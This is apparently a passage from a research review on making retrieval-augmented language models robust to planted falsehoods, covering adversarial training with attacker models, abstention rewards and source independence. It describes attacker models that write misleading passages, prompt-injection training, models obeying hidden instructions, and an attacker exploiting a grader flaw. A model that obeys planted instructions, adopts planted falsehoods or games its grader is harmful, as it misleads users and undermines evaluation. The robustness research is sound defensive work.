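The most relevant baseline for RAAT is ordinary fine-tuning on all four versions, which uses the same kinds of bad passage without searching for the worst. RAAT beats it by 2.5 points on average. The advantage is 2.9 points both with and without a counterfactual passage, and adding that passage lowers either reader's score by about one point. The adversarial step therefore improved the reader's answers in general but did not make it more resistant to false passages than ordinary fine-tuning did.

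Removing the noise-naming task lowered average accuracy by only 0.5 points. Removing the penalty lowered it by 0.7 points, mostly because accuracy with random passages fell by 2.9 points. Accuracy with counterfactual passages rose slightly.

RAAT's advantage also looks small on newer models. Ding and colleagues found that it did worse than simple fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B. *Compete to Complete* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retrained several methods with Qwen2-7B. RAAT averaged 62.0 over seven benchmarks, and RbFT, which has no attacker, averaged 60.4. Those benchmarks use ordinary search results, so the scores are weak evidence of how well either method handles planted falsehoods.

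### ATM: an attacker that writes

RAAT trains its reader on the same counterfactual passage each time a question repeats. In *ATM*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024) replaced the prepared passages with ones written by a second language model, which learns to make them more damaging. The reader was Llama-2-7B-chat, and the attacker was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They first fine-tuned the reader on ordinary search results, then repeated the following steps for up to three rounds.

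1. The attacker receives a question and a highly ranked passage as an example, and writes several false passages in a similar style.
2. A program shows the reader each false passage $d'$ on its own and measures the perplexity of the correct answer $a$, which has $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(a \mid q, d') = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a_t \mid a_{<t},\, q,\, d')\Big)$$

3. For each question, the false passage with the highest perplexity and the one with the lowest form a pair. Training makes the attacker more likely to write passages like the first and less likely to write passages like the second.
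4. The program mixes the false passages with the search results and shuffles the order.
5. The reader trains on the shuffled list, with the correct answer as its target.

If the reader gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is $1/\sqrt{0.01} = 10$. A less damaging passage that leaves them at 0.8 and 0.45 gives about 1.7. Step 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse texts. With $A$ as the attacker, $A_0$ as a frozen reference copy, $\sigma$ as the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ as a constant, the loss is

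$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{A(d'_{\text{high}})}{A_0(d'_{\text{high}})} - \beta\log\frac{A(d'_{\text{low}})}{A_0(d'_{\text{low}})}\right)$$

The comparison with $A_0$ discourages the attacker from drifting far from its original way of writing.

The reader's own loss has two parts. If $D$ is the original list of passages and $D'$ the attacked one, then

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, D') + \alpha \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid a_{<t}, q, D)\ \|\ p(\cdot \mid a_{<t}, q, D')\,\big]$$

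The first part is ordinary fine-tuning on the attacked list. The second measures how far the attack has moved the reader's predictions. Suppose the reader gives "Wilhelm" 0.9 and "Albert" 0.1 with the original passages, and 0.5 each after the attack. The second part is then $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37, before multiplying by $\alpha$, which Zhu and colleagues set to 0.2.

The test combined five Wikipedia passages with five false ones for each question, and the model that wrote the false passages varied. Each cell shows exact-match accuracy in per cent before the adversarial rounds and after two of them.

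| Writer of the false test passages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.3 → 54.2 | 57.8 → 59.8 | 44.9 → 47.3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 48.0 → 52.8 | 59.0 → 61.7 | 43.9 → 44.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 41.4 → 44.1 | 47.2 → 52.3 | 42.7 → 44.2 |

The gains are all positive but vary in size, and a third round lowered more of these scores than it raised. On the Mixtral-8x7B passages, RAAT scored well below ATM on Natural Questions (48.1%) but slightly above it on TriviaQA (60.6%).

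Much of the gain on Natural Questions depends on the second part of the loss. With $\alpha = 0$, the reader's best score in three rounds was 48.1%, only 1.8 points above where it started. With a large $\alpha$ of 0.5, accuracy fell to 41.7% after three rounds, possibly because the second part favours consistent predictions whether or not they are correct.

Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the attack during the first round. On Natural Questions, the reader's F1 score was 58.9 after training on the full attack, 56.7 without the shuffling, and 54.4 without the false passages, slightly below the 55.7 it had scored before the round. This shows that training on false passages helps, but it doesn't show that the attacker has to keep learning. In the published algorithm, the reader trains on passages written before that round's update to the attacker, so the first-round passages come from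 an attacker that has been prompted but not yet trained. Separating the two effects would require training a reader for three rounds against a frozen attacker, which Zhu and colleagues don't report.

Wallace and colleagues compared fixed and changing attackers for prompt injection, in which a web page or message contains hidden instructions to the model. They trained a model from the GPT-5 series against three attackers: one that was frozen, one that was frozen but could test its attempts on the defender first, and one that trained alongside the defender. Training with the third attacker gave the fastest improvement and the most robust final model. This is good evidence for using a changing attacker, but resisting prompt injection is in one respect simpler than discounting unreliable sources. A model can ignore every instruction in a retrieved page and still answer the question, but it can't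 ignore every factual claim without losing the benefit of retrieval.

### Attacks on several rounds of retrieval

*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) adopts ATM's alternating scheme for a larger search system. But RAAT and ATM both assume that the reader receives all its passages at once. When a model searches in several rounds, a falsehood in the first round can change what it searches for in the second. Suppose the question is where the first physics laureate was born. A reader that believes the Einstein blog post will search for Einstein's birthplace and wrongly answer Ulm, based on accurate pages about Einstein. A training set with a fixed list of passages can't reproduce this, because the later passages depend on the reader's searches.

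Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation*, address this setting with a method called CARE. They argue that supervised fine-tuning on predetermined noisy passages adapts poorly to long contexts. CARE alternates between two steps. In the first, a reward model assesses whether the reader's response is accurate, and the method rewrites the context to lower that reward. It does so with text gradients, which are suggestions in words for changing a text so as to move a score in the desired direction. In the second step, reinforcement learning trains the reader on the altered contexts to raise the reward. With $r$ as the reward, the objective is the min-max formula turned upside down:

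$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{z}\ r\big(\theta,\, z(x)\big)\Big]$$

The examples progress from easy to hard, which keeps training smooth. GRPO would get no useful signal from an attack that defeats the reader on every attempt or on none. Training the attacker can have the same problem. *RIPRAG* (2025) trains an attacker using only whether each attack succeeded, which provides little information when almost all attempts fail or almost all succeed.

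Ren and colleagues report that CARE outperforms existing methods in several noisy settings on multi-step benchmarks. Its reward model may be a weak point, because an attacker can also lower the reward by getting a good response graded badly. An attacker in experiments by Wallace and colleagues found such a flaw. The defender had been told not to output symbols or pictograms, so the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the reply as a violation.

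The retriever can also serve as the adversary. In CARL, the method proposed in *Compete to Complete*, the retriever and reader train in turn, and the reader learns to pick out the useful passage from a set that also contains useless ones. With Qwen2-7B, CARL averaged 64.7 over the seven benchmarks, compared with RAAT's 62.0. Without the retriever the average was 59.3, but that version also lost the benefit of better search results, so the 5.4-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the adversary alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the two effects. CARL's adversary can choose only existing passages, and it gives the reader those least similar to the question, which makes them a poor substitute for persuasive falsehoods. Liu and colleagues varied the number of training rounds on four benchmarks, and on three of them performance fell slightly after its peak.

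### What a training attacker leaves unexplored

Training covers only the changes in the attacker's set $\mathcal{Z}$. If $\mathcal{Z}_{\text{all}}$ contains everything a real attacker could write, then

$$\max_{z\in\mathcal{Z}} L(\theta, z(x), y)\ \le\ \max_{z\in\mathcal{Z}_{\text{all}}} L(\theta, z(x), y)$$

The language model can therefore have a low loss against the training attacker but a high loss against another attacker. The gap can be even wider in practice, because the attacker model finds good attacks in its set but isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

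ATM's training objective limits the kinds of attack its attacker finds. The attacker learns to make the correct answer less probable, not to make the reader give a particular false one. For a question about Natalie Portman's character in *Star Wars*, Padmé Amidala, the attacker's early passages clumsily cited unverified rumours about other roles. Later passages supplied names such as "Padmé Amidicla", which may disrupt the prediction of the right name but are not falsehoods anyone would want to spread. ATM also scores each false passage separately, so the attacker gets no reward for writing several that appear to corroborate one another.

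ATM's attacker doesn't have to get its passages retrieved, because the program inserts them directly. By contrast, *Confundo* (2026) trains a model to write false passages, with additional rewards for passages that are retrieved, remain effective when wording changes and avoid detection. The attack in *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents the false answer as an update, with invented events that explain why the accepted answer no longer holds. ATM's attacker might find that strategy, but its reward doesn't specifically favour it.

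The starting material also limits the kinds of documents used in training. RAAT's counterfactual passages are Wikipedia text with one entity changed, and ATM's attacker imitates a highly ranked search result. Nothing in either method encourages training on forum threads, press releases or official notices.

The choice of attacker model also affects the results. ATM's attacker and the two Mixtral models in the tests come from the same company, so Llama-3-70B provides a more independent check. On Natural Questions, ATM's reader scored 10 points lower against Llama's passages than against those from Mixtral-8x7B. RetRobust, a 13-billion-parameter reader trained without an attacker model, scored 49.1% against the Llama passages, while ATM scored 44.1% after two rounds of training and 46.3% after three. But ATM did better than RetRobust on TriviaQA, so the evidence for transfer is mixed.

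An attacker trained against only one defender may settle on a few tricks that work against that defender. Wallace and colleagues saw this in early experiments, so they trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. They trained GPT-5.6 on the resulting attacks, and it resisted every attack in a collection that people had written for a 2025 competition. This is better evidence of robustness than success against the training attacker, but the competitors had not designed their attacks to defeat GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may still find classes of attack that their model does not consider. A harder test would use attacks that independent researchers devise after training, with knowledge of the defence.

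Training against these attackers does little to discourage a reader model from distrusting every source. In RAAT and ATM, the target is always the question set's original answer, which rewards reliance on memory. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) deals with a similar problem in training models to refuse harmful requests. Its attacker also rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. The equivalent for a reader model would be an attacker that makes true passages look doubtful, with the reader tested on facts it doesn't already know.

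## Rewarding the reader for weighing evidence before it answers

Reinforcement learning lets a trainer change what counts as success as well as which passages the reader sees. The reward can differ between a wrong answer and an abstention, or between a supported answer and a lucky guess.

### Why exact match encourages guessing

Search agents usually train with an exact-match reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't. An abstention never matches, so it scores the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p$, which is higher than the reward for abstaining even if $p$ is only 1%.

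When a correct answer earns 1 and both wrong answers and abstentions earn 0, GRPO steadily discourages abstention. Suppose the reader makes eight attempts at a question it rarely gets right. It abstains four times, guesses wrongly three times and guesses correctly once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each. The four guesses average +0.38 and the four abstentions average −0.38, so training makes guessing more likely.

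Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on questions that all had answers, using a prompt that allowed abstention. They then tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted. Within 100 updates, its abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% in three separate runs. The original 47% doesn't show that the model was good at detecting missing evidence, though, because the models they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present.

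### A price for wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. Answering then has the expected reward

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ the threshold is about 9%, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is 50%, as in Pham Van and Tran's scoring rule. To set a threshold $t$, the trainer chooses $\lambda = t/(1-t)$, so a reader that should answer only when it is at least 80% sure needs a penalty of $\lambda = 4$. The table applies the rule to the question of when the village mill closed. When a newspaper contradicted a blog, the better answer had a 79% chance of being right, and when two equally good newspapers disagreed, the year each one gave had a 50% chance.

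| Penalty $\lambda$ | Threshold | Newspaper against blog | Newspaper against newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Answer | Answer |
| 0.1 | 9% | Answer | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | Answer | No difference |
| 4 | 80% | Abstain | Abstain |

Yang and colleagues use a mild penalty of 0.1, under which a reader that followed the rule perfectly would still guess among ten equally likely candidates. They also tried several penalties in short runs, where abstention on questions with deleted evidence rose from 31.3% to 44.9% as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.2, while accuracy on the unaltered collection fell from 24.7% to 20.9%. The reader presumably abstained so often even without a penalty because the training set included questions with deleted evidence, on which abstaining earned the full reward of 1. Including such questions may therefore matter at least as much as the penalty.

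Their reward also depends on what the agent found. A correct answer earns only 0.25 if the agent never retrieved the passage that supports it, which raises the threshold to

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.25+\lambda} = \frac{0.1}{0.35} \approx 29\%$$

An agent that has only a memory or an unsupported claim to rely on therefore has more reason to abstain or keep searching. The agent also gets a bonus for retrieving the supporting passage and the articles that lead to it. It gets this bonus whether it then answers or abstains, so the bonus doesn't change the threshold for answering. Both methods need training data that lets a program identify which passage is the evidence.

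The rule describes the best choice when the reader's estimate of its own chance of being right is accurate. A reader that wrongly gives Einstein a 95% chance will answer even when $\lambda$ is 4. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't guarantee accurate estimates after training.

### How GRPO cancels the penalty

The threshold can also disappear during training, because standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take a group of $G$ attempts with no correct answer, in which the reader abstained $k$ times and answered wrongly $G-k$ times. The mean reward is $-\lambda(G-k)/G$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

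$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

Both the numerator and the denominator contain $\lambda$, so it cancels. With two abstentions and six wrong answers, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, whether the penalty is 1 or a millionth. Two correct answers and six wrong ones would get the same advantages, as in the earlier Nobel example. When the reader has no correct attempt, GRPO therefore reinforces an abstention as strongly as it would a correct answer.

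Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards can push a reader to abstain when the reward rule favours answering. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the reader abstains in four of eight attempts and answers in the other four, with a 25% chance of being right each time. An answer has an expected reward of 0.175, compared with 0 for abstaining, so the reader should answer. But about 32% of such groups contain no correct answer, and in those each abstention gets an advantage of +1. In the remaining groups an abstention usually gets only −0.25 or −0.50. The average over all groups is about +0.07, so training makes abstention more likely.

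Yang and colleagues saw this happen on a large scale. With standard GRPO and a penalty of 0.1, abstention on questions that did have an answer rose to between 61% and 79% within 50 updates. They fixed the problem by subtracting the mean without dividing:

$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)$$

In the example above, an abstention now gets about −0.09 on average, and training favours answering. Rewards differ by only 0.1 in a group with no correct answer but by up to 1.1 in a group that has one, so groups with correct answers influence the reader far more.

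### A reward for abstaining

A trainer can also give wrong answers zero reward and abstentions a small positive reward $r$. Answering then has the higher expected reward when the probability $p$ of being correct exceeds $r$. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent. When reinforcement learning started from the off-the-shelf model, an abstention reward of only 0.05 led it to abstain on 99.9% of questions.

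They attribute the collapse to a bias towards the easier action, since abstaining takes one step and searching takes several. Normalization probably contributed, because their method also divides by the group's standard deviation, so $r$ cancels just as $\lambda$ does when a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers.

The collapse did not occur when they first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 searches by a stronger model. A fixed reward of 0.2 then raised precision, the share of given answers that were correct, from 55.9% to 64.9%, but lowered accuracy over all questions from 55.2% to 48.8%. A fixed reward is the same for easy and hard questions, so they designed AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), which sets the reward for each question separately.

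1. An agent trained without abstention answers every training question several times. Its success rate on question $i$ is $p_i$, with a minimum of 0.05.
2. The base reward for abstaining on that question is $1 - p_i^{\gamma}$. The trainer chooses $\gamma$, called the courage factor, between 0 and 1. Lower values encourage the agent to attempt more questions.
3. During training, a program compares the abstention rate with the rate these success rates imply. If the agent abstains too often the reward falls, and if it abstains too seldom the reward rises.

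With $\gamma = 0.2$, the reward for abstaining is 0.45 on a question the earlier agent almost always failed, 0.13 on one it answered correctly half the time, and 0 on one it always got right. If the agent's success rates have not changed since the first step, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the agent's chance of being right is above about 25%. With $\gamma = 1$, the threshold is 50%.

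At $\gamma = 0.2$, after the same initial fine-tuning, precision rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. For every 1,000 questions, the agent gave 23 fewer correct answers and about 157 fewer wrong ones. Its precision was slightly higher than with the fixed reward of 0.2, and its accuracy was four points higher. Changing the training data instead of the reward gave erratic results. When 30% of the reinforcement-learning questions were unanswerable, an agent trained from the off-the-shelf model abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, while one first trained on demonstrations abstained on 1.8%.

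AWA-RL's first step has a weakness when sources are unreliable, because the reward depends on how often the agent usually answers a question correctly, not on the passages it has retrieved this time. On a question with a past success rate of 90%, abstaining earns a base reward of about 0.02, even if the current search has returned only a false page. The training searches also used an ordinary copy of Wikipedia with no planted falsehoods. AWA-RL therefore mainly teaches an agent to recognize hard questions, which is only part of recognizing bad evidence.

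An outside test by Yang and colleagues was less favourable. They ran the released AWA-RL agent on questions whose evidence had been deleted, and it never explicitly abstained. It requested a fifth search when the limit was four in 59.6% of cases, exceeded the length limit in 13.6%, and gave a wrong answer in 26.8%. Zhang and colleagues had trained the agent with up to 20 turns, so the four-search limit explains much of the failure, but not the wrong answers.

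### Knowledgeable-R1 and the reinforcement of memory

None of these rewards helps a reader that never produces the correct answer once it has seen a false passage. If all its attempts at the Nobel question name Einstein, every exact-match reward is zero and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, which gets the missing answers from the reader's memory.

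1. The reader answers each question 16 times with the passages and 16 times without them. A program rewards each answer by exact match.
2. The program compares each memory answer with the other memory answers, as in ordinary GRPO. This trains the reader to recall answers when it has no passages.
3. It then puts the passages back into the prompt and computes how probable each memory answer would be there, word for word. The reader writes nothing new in this step.
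4. Passage-based answers get the sum of two advantages. The local advantage compares an answer with the other passage-based answers, and the global advantage compares it with a pool $\mathcal{U}$ of both kinds of answer.
5. Memory answers, scored with the passages present, get only the global advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(\mathcal{U})}{\mathrm{std}(\mathcal{U})}$$

6. If this advantage is negative, the program multiplies it by $\beta$, a number between 0.01 and 1. Training then combines the objectives from steps 2, 4 and 5 with equal weight.

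Suppose there are four answers of each kind instead of 16. All four passage-based answers are "Einstein", three of the memory answers are "Röntgen", and the other memory answer is wrong. The passage-based answers all have the same reward, so their local advantage is zero. The pool of eight rewards has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so each "Röntgen" gets an advantage of +1.29, each "Einstein" gets −0.77, and the wrong memory answer gets $-0.77\beta$. Training makes the reader more likely to answer "Röntgen" when it is shown the blog post, although none of its passage-based answers was "Röntgen".

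The developers tested the method on ConFiQA, a benchmark of questions with correct or deliberately falsified passages, after training on equal numbers of both. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's exact-match accuracy in per cent. All rows except the first use false passages.

| Training | Multi-step questions | Questions with several conflicts | Single-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no passages | 25.93 | 25.82 | 32.31 |
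| None | 13.47 | 8.06 | 11.31 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.92 | 21.05 | 21.97 |
| GRPO | 26.94 | 19.74 | 26.01 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 43.94 | 37.34 | 29.40 |

On multi-step questions, accuracy with false passages rose from 13.47% to 43.94%, while GRPO reached 26.94%. The advantage was much smaller on single-step questions, where the trained model still scored lower than the untrained model answering from memory. The lead over GRPO showed no steady trend with model size. On multi-step questions it was 8.9 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 17.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.9 for Qwen2.5-14B. On the other two sets, the 14B model led by less than two points.

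These gains are large, but the design suggests that they come more from reliance on memory than from judgement of sources. Step 3 gives the reader a prompt that contains passages, but the target is an answer written without them. The reader can therefore meet the objective by learning to give the answer it would have given without the passages, and it doesn't need to compare them or notice a fault in one.

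The multiplier $\beta$ adds to this effect. The program lowers it when passage-based answers outscore memory answers, and on one ConFiQA set it fell from 0.23 to 0.01 within eight updates. From then on, a wrong memory answer carried a hundredth of the normal penalty. The developers interpret the drop as a sign that training had detected unreliable context. Their update rule implies the opposite, that passages were on average the better guide and the method was reducing the penalty for wrong memory answers despite this.

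Without any passages, the reader's accuracy on the multi-step questions used for the false-passage test rose from 25.92% before training to 36.70% after it, while GRPO raised it only to 31.48%. Better recall therefore accounts for part of the improvement but not all of it, because the trained model scored higher with false passages (43.94%) than with none. The false passages may still contain accurate information about other steps of the question.

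A mixture of correct and false passages tests judgement better, because the reader can find the right answer in the text if it can tell which passage to believe. On these mixtures, Knowledgeable-R1 scored only slightly higher than GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B (76.33% against 75.33%) and lower with Llama-3.1-8B (73.67% against 76.58%).

The trained reader still uses correct passages, scoring 75.08% with them on multi-step questions, only slightly below GRPO. This is the strongest argument that it judges its sources. But the reader could also get its results on both false and correct passages by giving the answer it remembers, if it has one, and otherwise following the passages. This rule works well on false passages when the reader knows the answer and on correct ones when it doesn't, without assessing the source.

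The developers also tried training with fewer false passages. Accuracy on false passages was 29.29% when 25% of the training passages were false and 17.34% when 1% were, compared with 14.31% for GRPO. They regard the remaining advantage at 1% as evidence of a genuine decision boundary. However, that advantage is small, and the steep decline suggests that the reader had largely learned how much to rely on passages in general. The decline is not conclusive evidence of this, since a reader learning real judgement would also need enough false examples.

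*After Retrieval, Before Generation* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct reward for deciding which source to trust. It uses GRPO to train a separate model, an allocator, to divide 100% between memory and retrieval. The allocator gets 3 points for leaning towards the right one, 1 point each for a complete output and for percentages that add up, and up to about 1 more for an explanation similar to one from a stronger model. But it decides from the question, before the system collects the passages. In the training data, retrieval is the right choice for questions about recent changes, and memory is the right choice for older trivia questions. The allocator can therefore earn its reward by recognizing which facts go out of date, which is useful but doesn't require judging a passage.

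### A reward for leaving out the bad material

Chen and colleagues' reward for SelectBench comes closer to the goal of selecting evidence. The model must use the supporting evidence in each item without adopting the bad text. It earns +1 for a correct and complete answer that adopts nothing forbidden, −1 for adopting a planted falsehood or obeying a hidden instruction, and 0 for any other wrong answer or a needless refusal. It also gets −1 if it fails to call the search tool, and it loses up to 1 point for excessive length.

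In effect, $\lambda$ is 1 for planted falsehoods and 0 for ordinary mistakes. Apart from length, the expected reward for answering is the chance of a clean correct answer minus the chance of adopting bad material. A wrong guess of the model's own isn't penalized, so the reward discourages the model from being misled by the passages but not from guessing.

They trained Qwen3.5-4B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every attempt has the same reward. The model attempted each question eight times, always with the same passages. One version assigned rewards using phrase-matching rules, and the other used a language model from DeepSeek as a judge. Both ran for 130 updates, with eight or nine questions per update. The table gives the results on the corrected test set, and its last row covers only the 275 items that contain a hidden instruction.

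| Outcome | Original model | Trained with rules | Trained with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict success (of 325) | 73 (22.46%) | 83 (25.54%) | 86 (26.46%) |
| Correct and complete (of 325) | 276 (84.92%) | 276 (84.92%) | 282 (86.77%) |
| Adopted forbidden text (of 325) | 236 (72.62%) | 225 (69.23%) | 224 (68.92%) |
| Obeyed a hidden instruction (of 275) | 14 (5.09%) | 18 (6.55%) | 16 (5.82%) |

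Strict success requires a correct answer and no adopted material. With the judge, 21 items improved from failure to success and 8 went the other way. Tested alone, that difference gives $p = 0.024$, but Chen and colleagues had planned nine comparisons. Correcting for all nine raises the value to 0.217, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The team also trained each version only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Resistance to hidden instructions did not improve.

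The scoring may understate how well the models selected evidence. To detect adoption, the program searches both the reasoning and the final answer for forbidden phrases. It ignores a phrase only if a negation closely precedes it or a word such as "false" closely follows it. A reader that reasons "the blog names Einstein, but the newspaper names Röntgen" could fail this test even though it is doing what the trainer wants. Of the original model's 276 correct answers, 203 failed because a forbidden phrase appeared in the reasoning or the final answer. The rule-based reward uses the same test, so it may discourage a reader from writing out its comparison of conflicting claims.

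The small gain on SelectBench is easier to interpret than Knowledgeable-R1's because better recall doesn't explain it. Chen and colleagues also tested the judge-trained model on 7,080 other questions, and its accuracy without passages was 17.98%, compared with 18.01% before training. Knowledgeable-R1, which reinforces memory, produced a large improvement, while judge training, which targets the selection of evidence, produced a small and uncertain one. The models, tests and lengths of training differ too much to show which reward is better.

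### When the right behaviour is too rare to reinforce

Even a well-designed reward has no effect on an action the reader never takes. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often an action has to succeed before a model learns it through reinforcement learning. They built a small text game to know exactly what a model had learned beforehand and what it should do next.

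In the game, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, with a key and a hammer beside it. The key normally works 80% of the time. In a changed world it never works and the hammer does. Each failure produces only the word "nothing", so the player has to weigh its earlier experience against the evidence in front of it. If the rule changes in a share $\nu$ of games, the probability that it has changed after $k$ failures is

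$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

For $\nu = 0.05$ this gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On the last attempt, switching is better above about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games, then applied GRPO with a reward for leaving the room. Before GRPO, the models switched about as often as the probabilities implied, 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. After GRPO, they switched 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two. The reward made their switching less like a graded belief and closer to a decision, and the rates moved in the right direction on both sides of the threshold.

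This changed when early switches were rare in the training games. Nine of ten runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in at most 1 in 232. In those 90 runs, GRPO made the switch even rarer because it kept rewarding the key. Most runs learned the switch for all nine obstacles in the test or for none of them.

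The best predictor was the number of successful groups a run could expect, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. If $q_i$ is the untrained model's chance of doing this in one attempt at problem $i$, $N$ is the number of attempts in a group and $r$ is the number of times each problem appears, the expected number is

$$D = \sum_i r\big(1-(1-q_i)^N\big)$$

About one run in ten learned the switch when the expected number of successful groups was about 10. The chance was even at about 35 groups and rose to nine in ten at about 80. Extra successes within a group add little, which is why many small groups work better than a few large ones. With the same total number of attempts, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4, compared with one of ten with groups of 256. Repeating problems also helped: one of ten runs succeeded when the 400 problems were shown once, and all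 ten succeeded when the same problems were shown eight times.

Suppose a reader has a 0.5% chance per attempt of noticing that the forum post copies the blog and therefore answering correctly. If it makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 similar questions, the expected number of questions with at least one such success is $1000 \times (1 - 0.995^8)$, or about 39. If the chance were 0.05%, the number would be about 4. The puzzle-world formula gives the reader slightly better than even odds of learning the skill in the first case and about a 3% chance in the second.

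The figure of 35 may not apply to a real reader. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and the game used a vocabulary of 108 words. Changes to the method also affected the number of groups needed. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, for example, raised it by about half. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wanted to repeat the experiment with OLMo-3-7B, an open model with ordinary training, but it made too many invalid moves to play whole games.

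A right answer to the Nobel question doesn't show how the reader reached it, whereas a win in the game's changed world shows that the model switched, because only the hammer opens the chest there. If the reader succeeds by recalling the name in most groups and by tracing the copied claim in very few, training will mostly reinforce recall. To reinforce comparing sources, a trainer needs questions the reader can't answer from memory and a reader that already compares sources occasionally.

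Demonstrations can supply those first occasional successes. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their agents on demonstrations of careful searching before training them with the penalized reward. Without this stage, the agent adopted a claim repeated on eight false pages for 69.4% of the questions it had otherwise answered correctly, compared with 58.8% for the untrained model. The reward favoured finding the primary evidence, but with the eight false pages this agent retrieved it in only 9.4% of its searches for an answer, so it had few successes to learn from.

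## Teaching the reader when agreement between passages counts

When eight pages make the same claim, eight writers may have checked it, or one may have checked it and seven copied. Bayes' rule shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a question has two candidate answers that are equally likely before reading, and each source picks the right one 80% of the time. One passage in favour of an answer multiplies its odds by $0.8/0.2 = 4$. If $n$ sources reached the same answer independently, the odds are

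$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^n$$

For eight independent sources, the odds are $4^8$, or 65,536 to 1. If seven of the sources copied the eighth, they would have repeated its answer whether it was right or wrong, so the odds stay at 4 to 1.

A reader model rarely knows which case it faces. Let $s$ be the probability that all eight pages go back to one source, and assume that otherwise they are independent. The odds are then

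$$\frac{0.8\,s + 0.8^8(1-s)}{0.2\,s + 0.2^8(1-s)}$$

With $s = 0.01$ this is about 87 to 1, and with $s = 0.1$ it is less than 12 to 1. Even a 1% chance of copying removes almost all the confidence that eight pages seem to provide. Eight independent sources would all make the same mistake only about once in 390,000 cases, so when eight pages agree on something false, the reason is nearly always copying.

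Copying can also change which answer is more likely. Suppose a primary source, meaning the original record of a fact, is right 95% of the time and contradicts the eight pages. The odds are about 3,450 to 1 against the primary source if the pages are independent, but 19 to 4 in its favour if they are copies.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, gives a formal test of independence. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) traces each record back to its roots, the sources that have nothing further behind them. If $R_u$ and $R_v$ are the accepted roots of two records, the records count as independent only if

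$$R_u \neq \varnothing, \qquad R_v \neq \varnothing, \qquad R_u \cap R_v = \varnothing$$

In the Nobel example, the forum post and the blog share a root, so they fail the test. The encyclopaedia and the newspaper pass only if neither copied from the other and they did not both draw on a third source. Even then, they may share a bias. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, who study how people weigh testimony, point out that sources are rarely fully independent, because they may have used the same data or have the same training or background. A reader's own memory may not be independent of the passages either, because the reader may have learned a claim from the same pages that the retriever returns.

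### How untrained models respond to repetition

Schuster and colleagues tested the effect of repetition with their tables of fictional facts. A government agency's table gave one value and social media users gave another. They varied how the social media claim appeared and measured how much each arrangement shifted the models' preference.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average shift (points) | Source preferred |
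|---|---|---|
| The same table twice, under one user's name | 30.0 | Social media |
| The same table twice, under two users' names | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table, with both users named above it | 6.2 | Government |

All 13 models switched to the social media claim when its table appeared twice, even though the same user had made it both times. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect. Most of the models' apparent preference for the majority was therefore a response to repeated text. Schuster and colleagues also told the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice. This reduced the bias, but in most cases the models did not return to their original ranking of sources.

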